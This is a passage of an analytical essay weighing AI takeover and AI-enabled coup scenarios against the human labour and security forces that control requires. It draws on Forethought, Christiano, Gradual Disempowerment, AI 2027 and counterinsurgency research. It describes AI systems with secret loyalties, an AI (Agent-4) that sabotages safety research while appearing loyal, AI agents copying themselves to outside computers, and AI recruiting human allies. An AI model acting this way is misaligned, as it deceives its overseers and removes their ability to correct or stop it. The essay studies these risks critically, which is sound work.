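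Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's dependence on people would be temporary. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also in the supplement, they argue that happy, healthy, free people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem an AI might have. Some economists' reasoning suggests otherwise, because even someone better at everything can gain by trading with someone weaker. MIRI replies that this stops being true when the stronger side gains more by overpowering the weaker one, as when people replaced horses with cars. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that technological progress would give a superintelligence more and more alternatives to human labour.

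The example of horses supports the claim that an AI would eventually have no use for human workers. But people kept their horses until they had engines. Similarly, an AI that seized control before it had good enough robots would have to keep its workers and make sure they kept working until it did.

Turchin tries to describe how an AI could get past this stage in a world without nanotechnology or extreme superintelligence. The AI first gains power in one country with human cooperation, and rules through human puppets because nobody would accept an AI ruling openly. It then has robots build more robots there, including humanoid ones to operate machinery designed for people. When it no longer needs humans, it attacks the rest of the world. Turchin identifies chip factories as the main difficulty and guesses that the build-up might take about a year.

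Turchin's scenario is unusually specific about who does the work. At first, the country's own officials and soldiers do it because they think they are serving a human government. The second stage is much harder to believe. Turchin says the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy, mostly underground, without other countries noticing. He concedes that hiding it could be difficult and that the country would be most vulnerable to attack during this period. He gives no calculation for the one-year estimate.

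To control people indefinitely, an AI would need them to keep obeying. The human allies Karnofsky describes could change their minds when they realised what they had joined, and people who cooperated under threat would have a reason to tell the police as soon as they felt safe. Secrecy helps the AI while it lasts, but the AI couldn't enslave or forcibly contain people, two of the outcomes Karnofsky includes in "defeat", without their knowing. Better technology does not guarantee control either. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but the Spaniards also had many thousands of local allies.

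### Future inventions and unpredictable moves

In 2014, MIRI's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked readers how an AI on an internet-connected computer could come to control "substantial physical resources". MIRI preferred answers that used technology scientists expected within 15 years and relied little on advanced nanotechnology. It also noted that people could reason about takeover without a particular route in mind.

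Microscopic machines appear in so many scenarios because they would solve most of the physical problems together. Turchin explains that an AI could build them quickly and in secret, and they could work without people and strike everyone at once. They might also give the AI new hardware to run on, so it could leave its data centres. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from biology that such machines are possible. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, and the ribosomes inside cells assemble a huge variety of structures from genetic instructions. Since evolution can only make small changes to what already exists, a good engineer should be able to do better.

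Algae are strong evidence that matter can copy itself with few resources, but they only make more algae. A machine that makes chips or weapons on command is a different invention, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that physical possibility doesn't prove engineers will succeed. Their example of good foresight shows how long engineering can lag behind what is physically possible. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books in the world could fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. More than sixty years later, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is larger than that cube and holds about a fifty-seventh as much.

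MIRI expects an AI to close such gaps much faster. In *The Problem*, it asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, which gives them about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that physical tests would slow them down. But it thinks they would plan like the designers of space probes, who use simulations to avoid expensive tests, and would favour very small machines because experiments on them are quick. This is a reasonable account of how an AI could save time, but how much it would save depends on how many physical tests it would still need, and nobody knows that for a machine that hasn't been designed yet.

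Yudkowsky and Soares also have a principled reason for leaving the details open. If people could list an opponent's moves, it wouldn't be smarter than they are. According to MIRI, people could anticipate a hundred new forms of attack "and still not have scratched the surface". In an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport. He can predict that they will arrive even though he can't predict each turn.

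Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to explain why it is consistent to be sure of an outcome but unsure of the steps that lead to it. Suppose a human player estimates the probability of each move that Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The player's predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, but if Deep Blue makes one, the player has probably missed something.

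But this confidence depends on knowing that the opponent has the means to win. Yudkowsky's friend has a car, and Deep Blue starts with as many pieces as its opponent, so both examples assume what Lee disputes. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 that meets a modern army. This comparison makes the same assumption, because the modern army already has its weapons, factories and supply lines.

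Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the whole approach in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complaining that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers little evidence for its thesis. They founded an AI company, so they have an interest in the question. But a claim that an AI would find some way to win is hard to test, because showing that one route fails doesn't rule out the others. The claim could still be true, but it is a poor basis for the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express.

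Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a way to make progress without predicting what a superintelligence would do. The research group observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has estimated how difficult particular inventions would be. It suggests asking whether a billion AI workers, each as good as the best human experts, could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years. If they could, smarter ones could too, and if not, the scenario needs something more than expert ability in large numbers. Such estimates can be right long before the technology exists. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, though Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples.

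The same method works for labour. Analysts can find out how many people it takes to run a power station or guard a hostile city without guessing a superintelligence's plan. An AI might need fewer, but anyone whose scenario relies on this can be asked how many fewer, and why.

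## The case that a small group could replace soldiers and officials with AI

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. Some researchers think AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of these people. In *On Violence* (1969), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that even totalitarian rulers depend on other people's support, and that robot soldiers might end this dependence.

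Arendt used "power" to mean people's ability to act together. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group does. Violence depends on weapons and other implements, so a few people can use it against many, but even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Arendt wrote that governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but that this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. In the Hungarian revolution, weapons changed hands within hours. During the 1968 student protests in France, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to win over his generals with concessions, which Arendt took as a sign that commands alone were not enough.

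Arendt allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and could "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". In an earlier version of the essay, *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she repeated a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The date was badly wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, applies her passage on robot soldiers to AI and drones.

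Arendt's exception for robot soldiers is about destroying people. She thought violence could destroy power and make people obey instantly, but could never create power. A ruler with robot soldiers could kill opponents without needing anyone's consent, but would still need people, or many more machines, to collect taxes and repair the water supply.

### Loyal machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument from soldiers to the whole government in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They say AI was far from this in April 2025 but could plausibly reach it within five or ten years. They think such AI would make coups easier in three ways.

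First, leaders could have AI workers that are loyal only to them. In one of Forethought's examples, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers. The manufacturer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so in some situations they will obey an illegal order. This is hard to prevent because military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. To stop a coup, a robot would have to refuse a general who insisted that an order was legal, and armies may not want robots that do that.

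Second, an AI could have a secret loyalty. A company's chief executive might tell the AI systems that develop the next model to make it loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including one the army later bought. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but according to Forethought these deceptions were basic and easy to detect. Detection might become harder if the inspectors had weaker AI than the company they were inspecting.

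Third, a few people might have exclusive access to the best AI. Lee expects rival laboratories to match any leading model within months, so the advantage would be brief. Forethought argues that once AI does the research, progress could be so fast that a lead of even a few months would be enormous. The leading company's chief executive might also have access to AI capabilities that the staff and the public lack.

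### Where the force would come from

Forethought describes several routes to power, which need very different forces.

| Route | Who or what supplies the force | What the plotters need first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open orders | Army robots that obey a head of state or general even when an order is illegal | An army that has replaced many soldiers with autonomous machines |
| Secret loyalty | Army robots that secretly obey someone outside the chain of command | An automated army whose tests missed the loyalty |
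| Hacking | Army robots that the plotters take over, while disabling others | An automated army and a large lead in hacking |
| Secret build-up | New machines from the plotters' own factories | Factories that run without people, and a government that notices too late |
| Military coup with AI advice | Human soldiers | Officers who rely on AI for information |
| Gradual takeover by a head of state | Existing police and officials, some of whom AI may replace | An office that already commands them |

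The first three routes use the state's own forces, so the plotters don't have to build or transport an army. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about automation but thinks competition between countries will push them to automate anyway. Hacking an automated military looks difficult because the plotters would have to capture many different systems at once, though the systems might share the same flaws if one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry.

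A secret build-up is the only route to a robot coup that doesn't require the army to automate first. In Forethought's scenario, a company replaces all its employees with AI, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make many small drones, which attack key officials and patrol the capital.

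This answers one of Lee's objections to the secret weapons factory, since a factory without workers has nobody to inform the police. But the factory would still need permits and deliveries, and a government worried enough to break up the company would presumably be watching it. Forethought recommends that governments judge a factory by what it could make, whatever its owner says it is for. The scenario also assumes an economy in which robots can already do almost any physical job.

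The last two routes use people. In Forethought's military coup scenario, most officers consult the same AI adviser. A few of them hack it so that it tells everyone else the coup already has broad support. The plotters then occupy government buildings with little opposition. The AI affects what soldiers believe about one another but doesn't replace any of them.

A head of state who removes checks on power gradually may need no soldiers at first. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI could watch far more people and prepare far more prosecutions. Police would still have to make the arrests, but each officer would see only one arrest that looked lawful, and would find that much easier to go along with than an order to storm parliament.

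### Whether a few battalions are enough

Forethought says a coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, because coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Keeping those forces out matters more than the number of battalions. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied why other forces stay out, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000.

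Singh calls a coup a coordination game, meaning a situation in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. He rejects the views that it is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. An officer who hears of a coup doesn't want to end up on the losing side or lead his soldiers into a fight with their own comrades, so he backs whichever side he expects most other officers to back, even if he dislikes it. The army therefore obeys the government as long as everyone expects it to, but will obey the plotters if everyone comes to expect that instead.

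Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. They seize a radio station and announce that the army is with them, or they gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, Davidson explained to Filan how a tenth of an army could win this way. It storms the important buildings and threatens the key commanders into silence. Most of the other soldiers may prefer the old government, but they don't know that their colleagues do too, and asking is dangerous.

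The reverse can also happen. In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the impression that soldiers were deserting the coup in great numbers, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach's 2017 review of Singh's book. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and cancelled the attack on parliament.

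About half of all coup attempts succeed. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, give Singh's total as 238 successes in 471 attempts. Their own data for 1950 to 2017 show 229 successes in 477 attempts. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, and officers outside it only 29%. Singh also found that coups by generals were more likely to succeed than coups by junior officers. He thinks this is because generals can use their contacts and authority to make victory look certain. But generals also command more troops and know more about the government's defences, so the difference doesn't prove that expectations decide the outcome.

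Singh's critics have found cases that fit his theory badly. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana whose plotters controlled the messages going out, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway. Orbach notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and argues that beliefs matter more than Singh allows. In Japan in 1936, rebels held much of central Tokyo and had the support of some senior officers, until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered the revolt put down. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

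The record therefore supports Forethought's claim that a small force can be enough, but it doesn't show that one usually is. These success rates don't show how many troops took part, and they come largely from countries unlike those that lead in AI. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counted 29 coups and attempts from 2010 onwards, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the UN's human development ranking. Coups have also become harder to carry out. Pew Research Center (2017) found that only a quarter of attempts between 2010 and November 2017 succeeded, compared with well over half between 1946 and 1969.

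### When the soldiers are machines

Singh's explanation depends on what soldiers fear and what they guess about one another. A robot that obeys one person neither fears nor guesses, so a plotter with such robots would not need to win them over. How everyone else would react is uncertain.

If the rest of the army were human, its officers would still want to be on the winning side, and a sudden display of force by machines might persuade them that the coup had won. But two of the reasons officers usually stand aside would be weaker. They would probably be less reluctant to fire on robots than on fellow soldiers. They also join a winning coup in the hope of keeping their positions, but Forethought expects the new ruler to be able to replace even loyal supporters with AI. Officers who understood this would have a strong reason to resist early.

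If the rest of the army were also machines, their reaction would depend on how people had designed them. Davidson told Filan that 10% of the machines could be enough if they were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. That design is plausible, because a cautious manufacturer might well program its robots to stop when they receive conflicting orders. But if the other 90% had instructions to defend the elected government, the plotter would have to beat a force nine times as large. A claim of victory on the radio wouldn't change what the robots did, though it might if the plotter controlled the information they relied on.

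A small group can win a coup because most of the army does nothing. With military robots, a government can partly decide in advance whether that will happen. Forethought suggests dividing command of the robots among many officers, buying them from several suppliers and fitting them with a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, it suggests banning the use of autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. This would deliberately preserve the dependence on people that Arendt described. A head of state who planned a coup would have good reason to oppose such rules, and Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them.

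### Seizing a capital and running a country

A coup can count as successful in the statistics without giving anyone lasting control. Albrecht and colleagues require the plotters to hold power for ten days, and the other dataset they build on uses a threshold of seven.

Davidson thinks that once everyone accepts the new rulers, the hard work is over and the rest is like "filling in the details". This is often right in an ordinary coup, because tax collectors, police and power station staff turn up the next morning and work for whoever is in charge. The plotters take over what Mann calls infrastructural power without having to build it. A small force can seize a capital in a day partly because it doesn't have to run the country itself.

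A ruler can also lose people's cooperation after taking power. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent. He argues that a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI could avoid this by replacing the people who refused to cooperate. Forethought similarly suggests that strikes and civil disobedience might no longer work.

Assuming that AI could replace striking workers is a much larger assumption than assuming that a ruler has a few battalions of robots. A strike by clerks would fail if AI could do their work on a computer. To break a strike by electricians, nurses and lorry drivers, the ruler would need enough robots that could do those jobs all over the country. In the scenario about the company, the drones patrol only the capital, and Forethought doesn't say who controls the other cities. Controlling them would take more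 people or machines if the population resisted more. A company that already had millions of general-purpose robots might manage it, but a general who had taken over some combat robots would not.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (November 2026) argues that controlling a state's computers doesn't bring political power unless people comply. One of its examples is Myanmar, where the army seized power through an ordinary human chain of command, then used its control of communications to strengthen its rule after 2021.

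Forethought could reply that AI would replace the people who have to comply. If the soldiers and officials are all loyal machines, controlling the computers comes close to controlling the state. But before that happens, there would be a long period in which AI runs much of the government's information while people still carry the guns and repair the power lines. During that period, a plotter could deceive people on a huge scale but would still need many of them to act.

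### How much of this holds in 2026

In April 2025 Forethought wrote that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for anyone to carry out a coup by hacking them. This still appears true in December 2026. No country is known to have replaced its soldiers with machines on the scale that the first three routes require. Drones are now common in war, but those that can destroy a vehicle can't search a house or hold a prisoner.

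Progress has been faster on other parts of the premise. OpenAI models have broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which shows that AI can now do much of the hacking plotters would need, although no robot army yet exists for them to hack. AI agents are also taking over work on the computer systems that governments rely on, such as scheduling and cyber defence. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* examines the danger such agents pose in a military setting, without assuming that they can use lethal force on their own. Its central case is a worked example, and the paper doesn't claim that any real military has the flaws it describes.

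For now, then, any available route to power still relies on human soldiers, police and officials. Davidson told Filan that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but look less secure against leaders who remove checks on their power step by step, as in Hungary and Venezuela. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* also describes this kind of consolidation as probably more plausible than a coup. Such a leader already commands the police and the civil service, and can use AI for surveillance, propaganda and legal work long before robots can make arrests. Police officers can still refuse orders, but the leader may never give one so plainly illegal that many refuse at once.

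## The case that control could pass to AI without a conquest

People might also obey an AI without ever receiving an order they wanted to refuse. Some researchers expect companies, armies and governments to keep handing more decisions to AI systems because of the advantages this brings. People would go on driving lorries and repairing power lines until robots could replace them. On this view, the need for physical presence would not prevent AI control, because people would do the physical work willingly and usually for pay.

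### Gaining influence by being useful

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, set out this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought things would probably not go wrong through a malicious AI suddenly overpowering humanity, and he described two other ways they could.

One way control could pass to AI without a conquest is that AI becomes very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, which are often not quite what people want. For example, reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime. A police force run this way would first drive down complaints, and eventually hide its failures and manipulate citizens to keep the numbers low. Companies would pursue profits in the same way. People would get richer for a while, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

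The other is that some AI systems come to seek influence. Training would not remove them, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They would start by making money for their owners and giving sensible advice. They would stop cooperating only when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order, find that it is ignored, and run into the same problem when they try to respond.

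That ending depends on how much of the army consists of machines. If the order was meant for human soldiers, the leaders could telephone the barracks or drive there. Christiano says armies, police forces and bureaucracies would become more automated, but he doesn't say how much of their physical work machines would do.

He now expects events to move much faster. In Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems would make the decisions on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than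 to 1%.

The scenario he gave in that interview also involves more force than the one from 2019. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises it as a much larger version of the Hugging Face attack. In it, a group of AI agents gains control of the company that made them and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government.

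Christiano allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that his gradual story assumed fairly broad use of AI, which very fast progress would make less likely. His current warning therefore gives only limited support to the idea of a peaceful handover. If superintelligence arrives within a year or two, people will have had little time to automate their armies and power stations, and the AI will have to find other ways to get people or machines to act for it. He suggests that it could, for example, recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

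### When economies, cultures and states no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever sought power. The paper observes that people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with their interests in two ways. The first is deliberate steering, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that people do the work, so an economy or state that neglected them too badly would stop functioning. This second way is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

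About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work instead, the money would go elsewhere, and businesses would eventually make things for whoever had it.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, in that beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs no matter how much the beliefs harmed people.

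Losses in one area would make the others harder to defend. Voters might want laws to protect their jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of those profits influencing politicians and public opinion. The resulting laws would let them replace more workers and grow richer. Meanwhile, a company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to competitors that didn't.

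In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues are most convincing about work that people do on computers. They use a cup of coffee to illustrate what a functioning economy produces. It depends on farmers and baristas as well as agricultural scientists, so an AI that replaced only the scientists would still need the others. They include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do everything. If the model is right, people who do physical work could become more important for a while before they stopped being needed.

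*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is fair, since mass unemployment or unrest could disrupt the building of data centres and robots. But an interruption would help people regain control only if they used it to do so.

### Human employees of AI managers

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman describe in more detail how an AI could use willing workers. They collect stories in which almost everyone dies, to answer people who ask how AI could cause this. They present the stories as possibilities, without assigning probabilities.

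In one story, public distrust of AGI creates a strong taboo against letting it affect anyone without their consent. Companies therefore keep their AGI in special facilities, where it can operate robots freely. Outside, it acts through human employees, who spend their days carrying out its polite instructions. Many of them realise that robots could do their jobs if the law allowed it, and feel that they provide little more than formal approval and a physical body. But companies run by AGI do so well that people entrust them with increasingly broad aims, such as making a business profitable.

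This arrangement needs no superhuman persuasion, because the employees are doing ordinary jobs for an AI boss. A safety rule requiring human approval could also fail without anyone breaking it, since a person approves every action but understands fewer and fewer of them.

The rest of the story is more violent. An AI on a social media platform has a robot deliver a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company, who copies the company's AGI in return. The two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humanity, more than a few percent, sides with them and wins a global war with their help. The AGI systems keep the survivors entertained while secretly building enough robots to run an economy without humans, and only then kill the survivors.

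Critch and Tsimerman therefore say who does the physical work at each stage, but control passes to the AGI through a war in which many of the fighters are human. They do not explain why so many people would fight for machines that had just seized power, beyond saying that some would want to join the rising side, as officers do in Singh's account of coups.

### A robot economy built in the open

In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe how an AI could get robots without building them in secret. They concede they can only guess at a superhuman AI's strategy, but unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, they think a scenario is much less valuable without details.

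The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI, Agent-4, has developed goals its makers didn't intend. Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity. It doesn't try to escape, because as long as it appears loyal, the company will trust it with more work, including designing its successor.

Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The researchers ask the company to suspend it and go back to an older model. Their memo leaks, the public is furious and foreign governments demand a pause. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then builds a successor devoted to making the world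 safe for Agent-4.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander describes a scenario in which governments arrange for people to do much of the physical work that an AI needs to take control. An arms race leads the United States and China to pursue full automation despite public objections, and machines run most of the economy by about 2029. The AI cites the race as a reason to deploy it more widely, which their leaders already want to do. Politicians and managers keep their positions, but their work is largely for show. The AI kills everyone with a biological weapon only after it has enough robots to do without people.

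Lee's objection about the secret weapons factory doesn't apply to this scenario, because governments want the robots and everybody knows about the factories. The scenario's weakest physical assumption is that most of the economy could be automated within about two years of AI surpassing human researchers.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. In November 2025, its authors added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to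 mid-2028.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as was predicted in the scenario for five months later. They all now expect that an AI will be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

The 2026 forecasts rely on evidence about software and AI research, which supports the part of the scenario set inside OpenBrain but gives little indication of how quickly governments would build robots or let them run the economy. The economist Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), puts the chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 robots will do simple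 jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed, but such robots, though useful, couldn't keep a power grid running.

### What takes the place of force

In all these scenarios, AI can gain control without force only if people keep giving it more responsibility, even after it has begun to worry them. In *AI 2027*, the safety team warns the company repeatedly, and each time the leaders find a reason to carry on.

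The usual explanation for why people would hand control to AI is competition. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, define AI takeover to include people voluntarily giving up their power to decide. They argue that a firm might want to keep some decisions for itself, but could have to hand them over to keep up with rivals that had already done so and become cheaper and faster. They suggest that this pressure may be strongest in the military. It is probably much weaker where physical work sets the pace, because a company that needs two years to build a factory gains little from having an AI make the manager's decisions in seconds.

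A country also loses much less by stopping if its rivals stop too. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues have since written *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course rather than predicting it, but presents it as plausible enough to aim for.

Finally, people have to be unable to take back what they have delegated. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano compared widespread delegation to hiring 100 billion employees who together were far more powerful than humanity. People would have nobody else to do the work, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them. The lack of replacements could become a problem long before AI was able to resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will soon do,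 so the skills could disappear even before those jobs were fully automated.

### Strikes and refusal

One objection is that the people who still do the physical work can stop. An AI that controlled every computer in a country but had no robots would lose its electricity if the staff of the power stations went home. As Arendt argued about rulers, the AI would keep its power only as long as people went along with it.

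Kulveit and colleagues reply that unions will lose leverage once employers can use AI instead. Replacing workers such as electricians again depends on capable robots. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, such robots already exist and only a taboo keeps people employed, so a strike might persuade the public to drop it.

Until there are robots like that, a strike would work but do a lot of harm. Cutting the power to the data centres could also cut it to hospitals, or shut down the AI systems that by then kept shops supplied. The more a country relied on AI, the more its people would suffer from their own strike. They would also worry about rival states. Christiano wrote in 2019 that states that slowed down would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", and in *AI 2027* that fear outweighs both the researchers' warnings and the public's anger.

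Strikers would also have to agree on what they were striking against. In Toronto, Christiano said that if a government tried to shut down AI, people in the street might not know whether to blame AI, the government or a technology company. In *AI 2027*, the White House drops the idea of replacing OpenBrain's chief executive after employees protest, but the employees do not use that leverage to stop Agent-4.

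The timing also makes a strike less likely. In Kulveit and colleagues' model, wages rise while the economy still needs human workers, so people would be striking when they were paid better than ever, over a danger that many of them doubted. A few hundred technicians in essential jobs could strike without first convincing the whole country, but their employers could afford to offer them a great deal to return to work.

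## How many security forces it takes to control a population

If many people refused to cooperate, an AI or a small ruling group would have to control them by force. Military planners' best-known estimate of the soldiers and police this takes is 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants. Sceptics about AI takeover can use the figure to argue that a hostile AI would need an enormous army. People who take the danger more seriously can reply that the figure is based on the experience of human forces that often didn't know who their enemies were, and that an AI able to watch everyone might need a far smaller force.

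### Where the rule of 20 comes from

Writers usually trace the figure to James Quinlivan, who ran RAND's research centre for the US Army. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), he asked how large a force it takes to create enough order for everyday civil life to go on. He argued that this depends on the size of the population and little on the number of rebels, because most of the force protects and controls ordinary people. He illustrated the range with past cases, counting soldiers and police together.

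| Case | Security forces per 1,000 inhabitants | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, early 1990s | 2.3 | Everyday policing |
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | 2.2 | Public order and control of the black market |
| Cambodia, UN mission | 2.2 | Supervising a ceasefire, an election and the local police |
| Punjab, India | 5.7 | Suppressing Sikh militants |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | Separating the sides in a looming civil war |
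| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | Defeating a communist insurgency |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 | Containing a conflict that lasted more than 25 years |

Only Malaya and Northern Ireland reached 20, and Quinlivan didn't call this a minimum. He described his cases as "suggestive rather than definitive" and noted that not all of them ended in success. The figures also depend on who is counted. Malaya had a Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active at any one time. Including the whole Guard would raise Malaya's ratio to nearly 60.

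Later writers turned the figure into a rule. The US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual of 2006 said that planners often considered 20 per 1,000 the minimum, though it warned that any fixed ratio depended on the situation. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) took the same ratio from a Pentagon advisory board and applied it to Iraq, where achieving ambitious goals would have required roughly 500,000 troops for five to eight years.

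### Larger forces do better, but there is no magic number

Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) tested the rule on 171 campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant of the contested area succeeded more often, but Friedman found no reliable threshold, at 20 per 1,000 or anywhere else, above which their chances rose sharply. Force size was also a poor predictor of who would win. In an overview with the same title, Woodford (2016) reports that recent studies generally agree that larger forces do better.

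Two analyses disagree about how much outnumbering insurgents improves a government's chance of success. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) describes a British defence laboratory's analysis of 34 conflicts, in which governments with ten times as many troops as insurgents had a 47% chance of success, and those with a hundred times as many had a 77% chance. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 cases since the Second World War and found that governments with an advantage of more than ten to one nearly always won. The two teams used different sets of conflicts, and counts of insurgents are partly guesses because insurgents hide.

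Governments also choose how many troops to send. They may send more when the rebels are strong, which would make large forces look less useful than they are. But they may also send more when they care most about winning, and this determination could help them in other ways, which would make large forces look more useful than they are. None of these studies can fully separate the effect of troop numbers from the effect of governments' reasons for sending troops.

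*Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that protecting and controlling a population takes more troops than hunting insurgents, and that for armies fighting abroad, coercing people takes more troops than winning them over. An AI that ruled by fear might therefore need more machines or helpers than one that people found tolerable.

The case for large numbers is strongest in cities. King (2022), in *Urban insurgency in the twenty-first century*, argues that rebels now fight in cities partly because armies have shrunk. Western forces are generally a third or a quarter of their Cold War size. In the 1950s, 60s and 70s, governments sent large numbers of troops into rebellious cities and drove insurgents into the countryside. In Belfast in 1972, British forces had about one soldier for every 15 people in the hostile Catholic population when they cleared the areas that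 the Irish Republican Army had closed to them.

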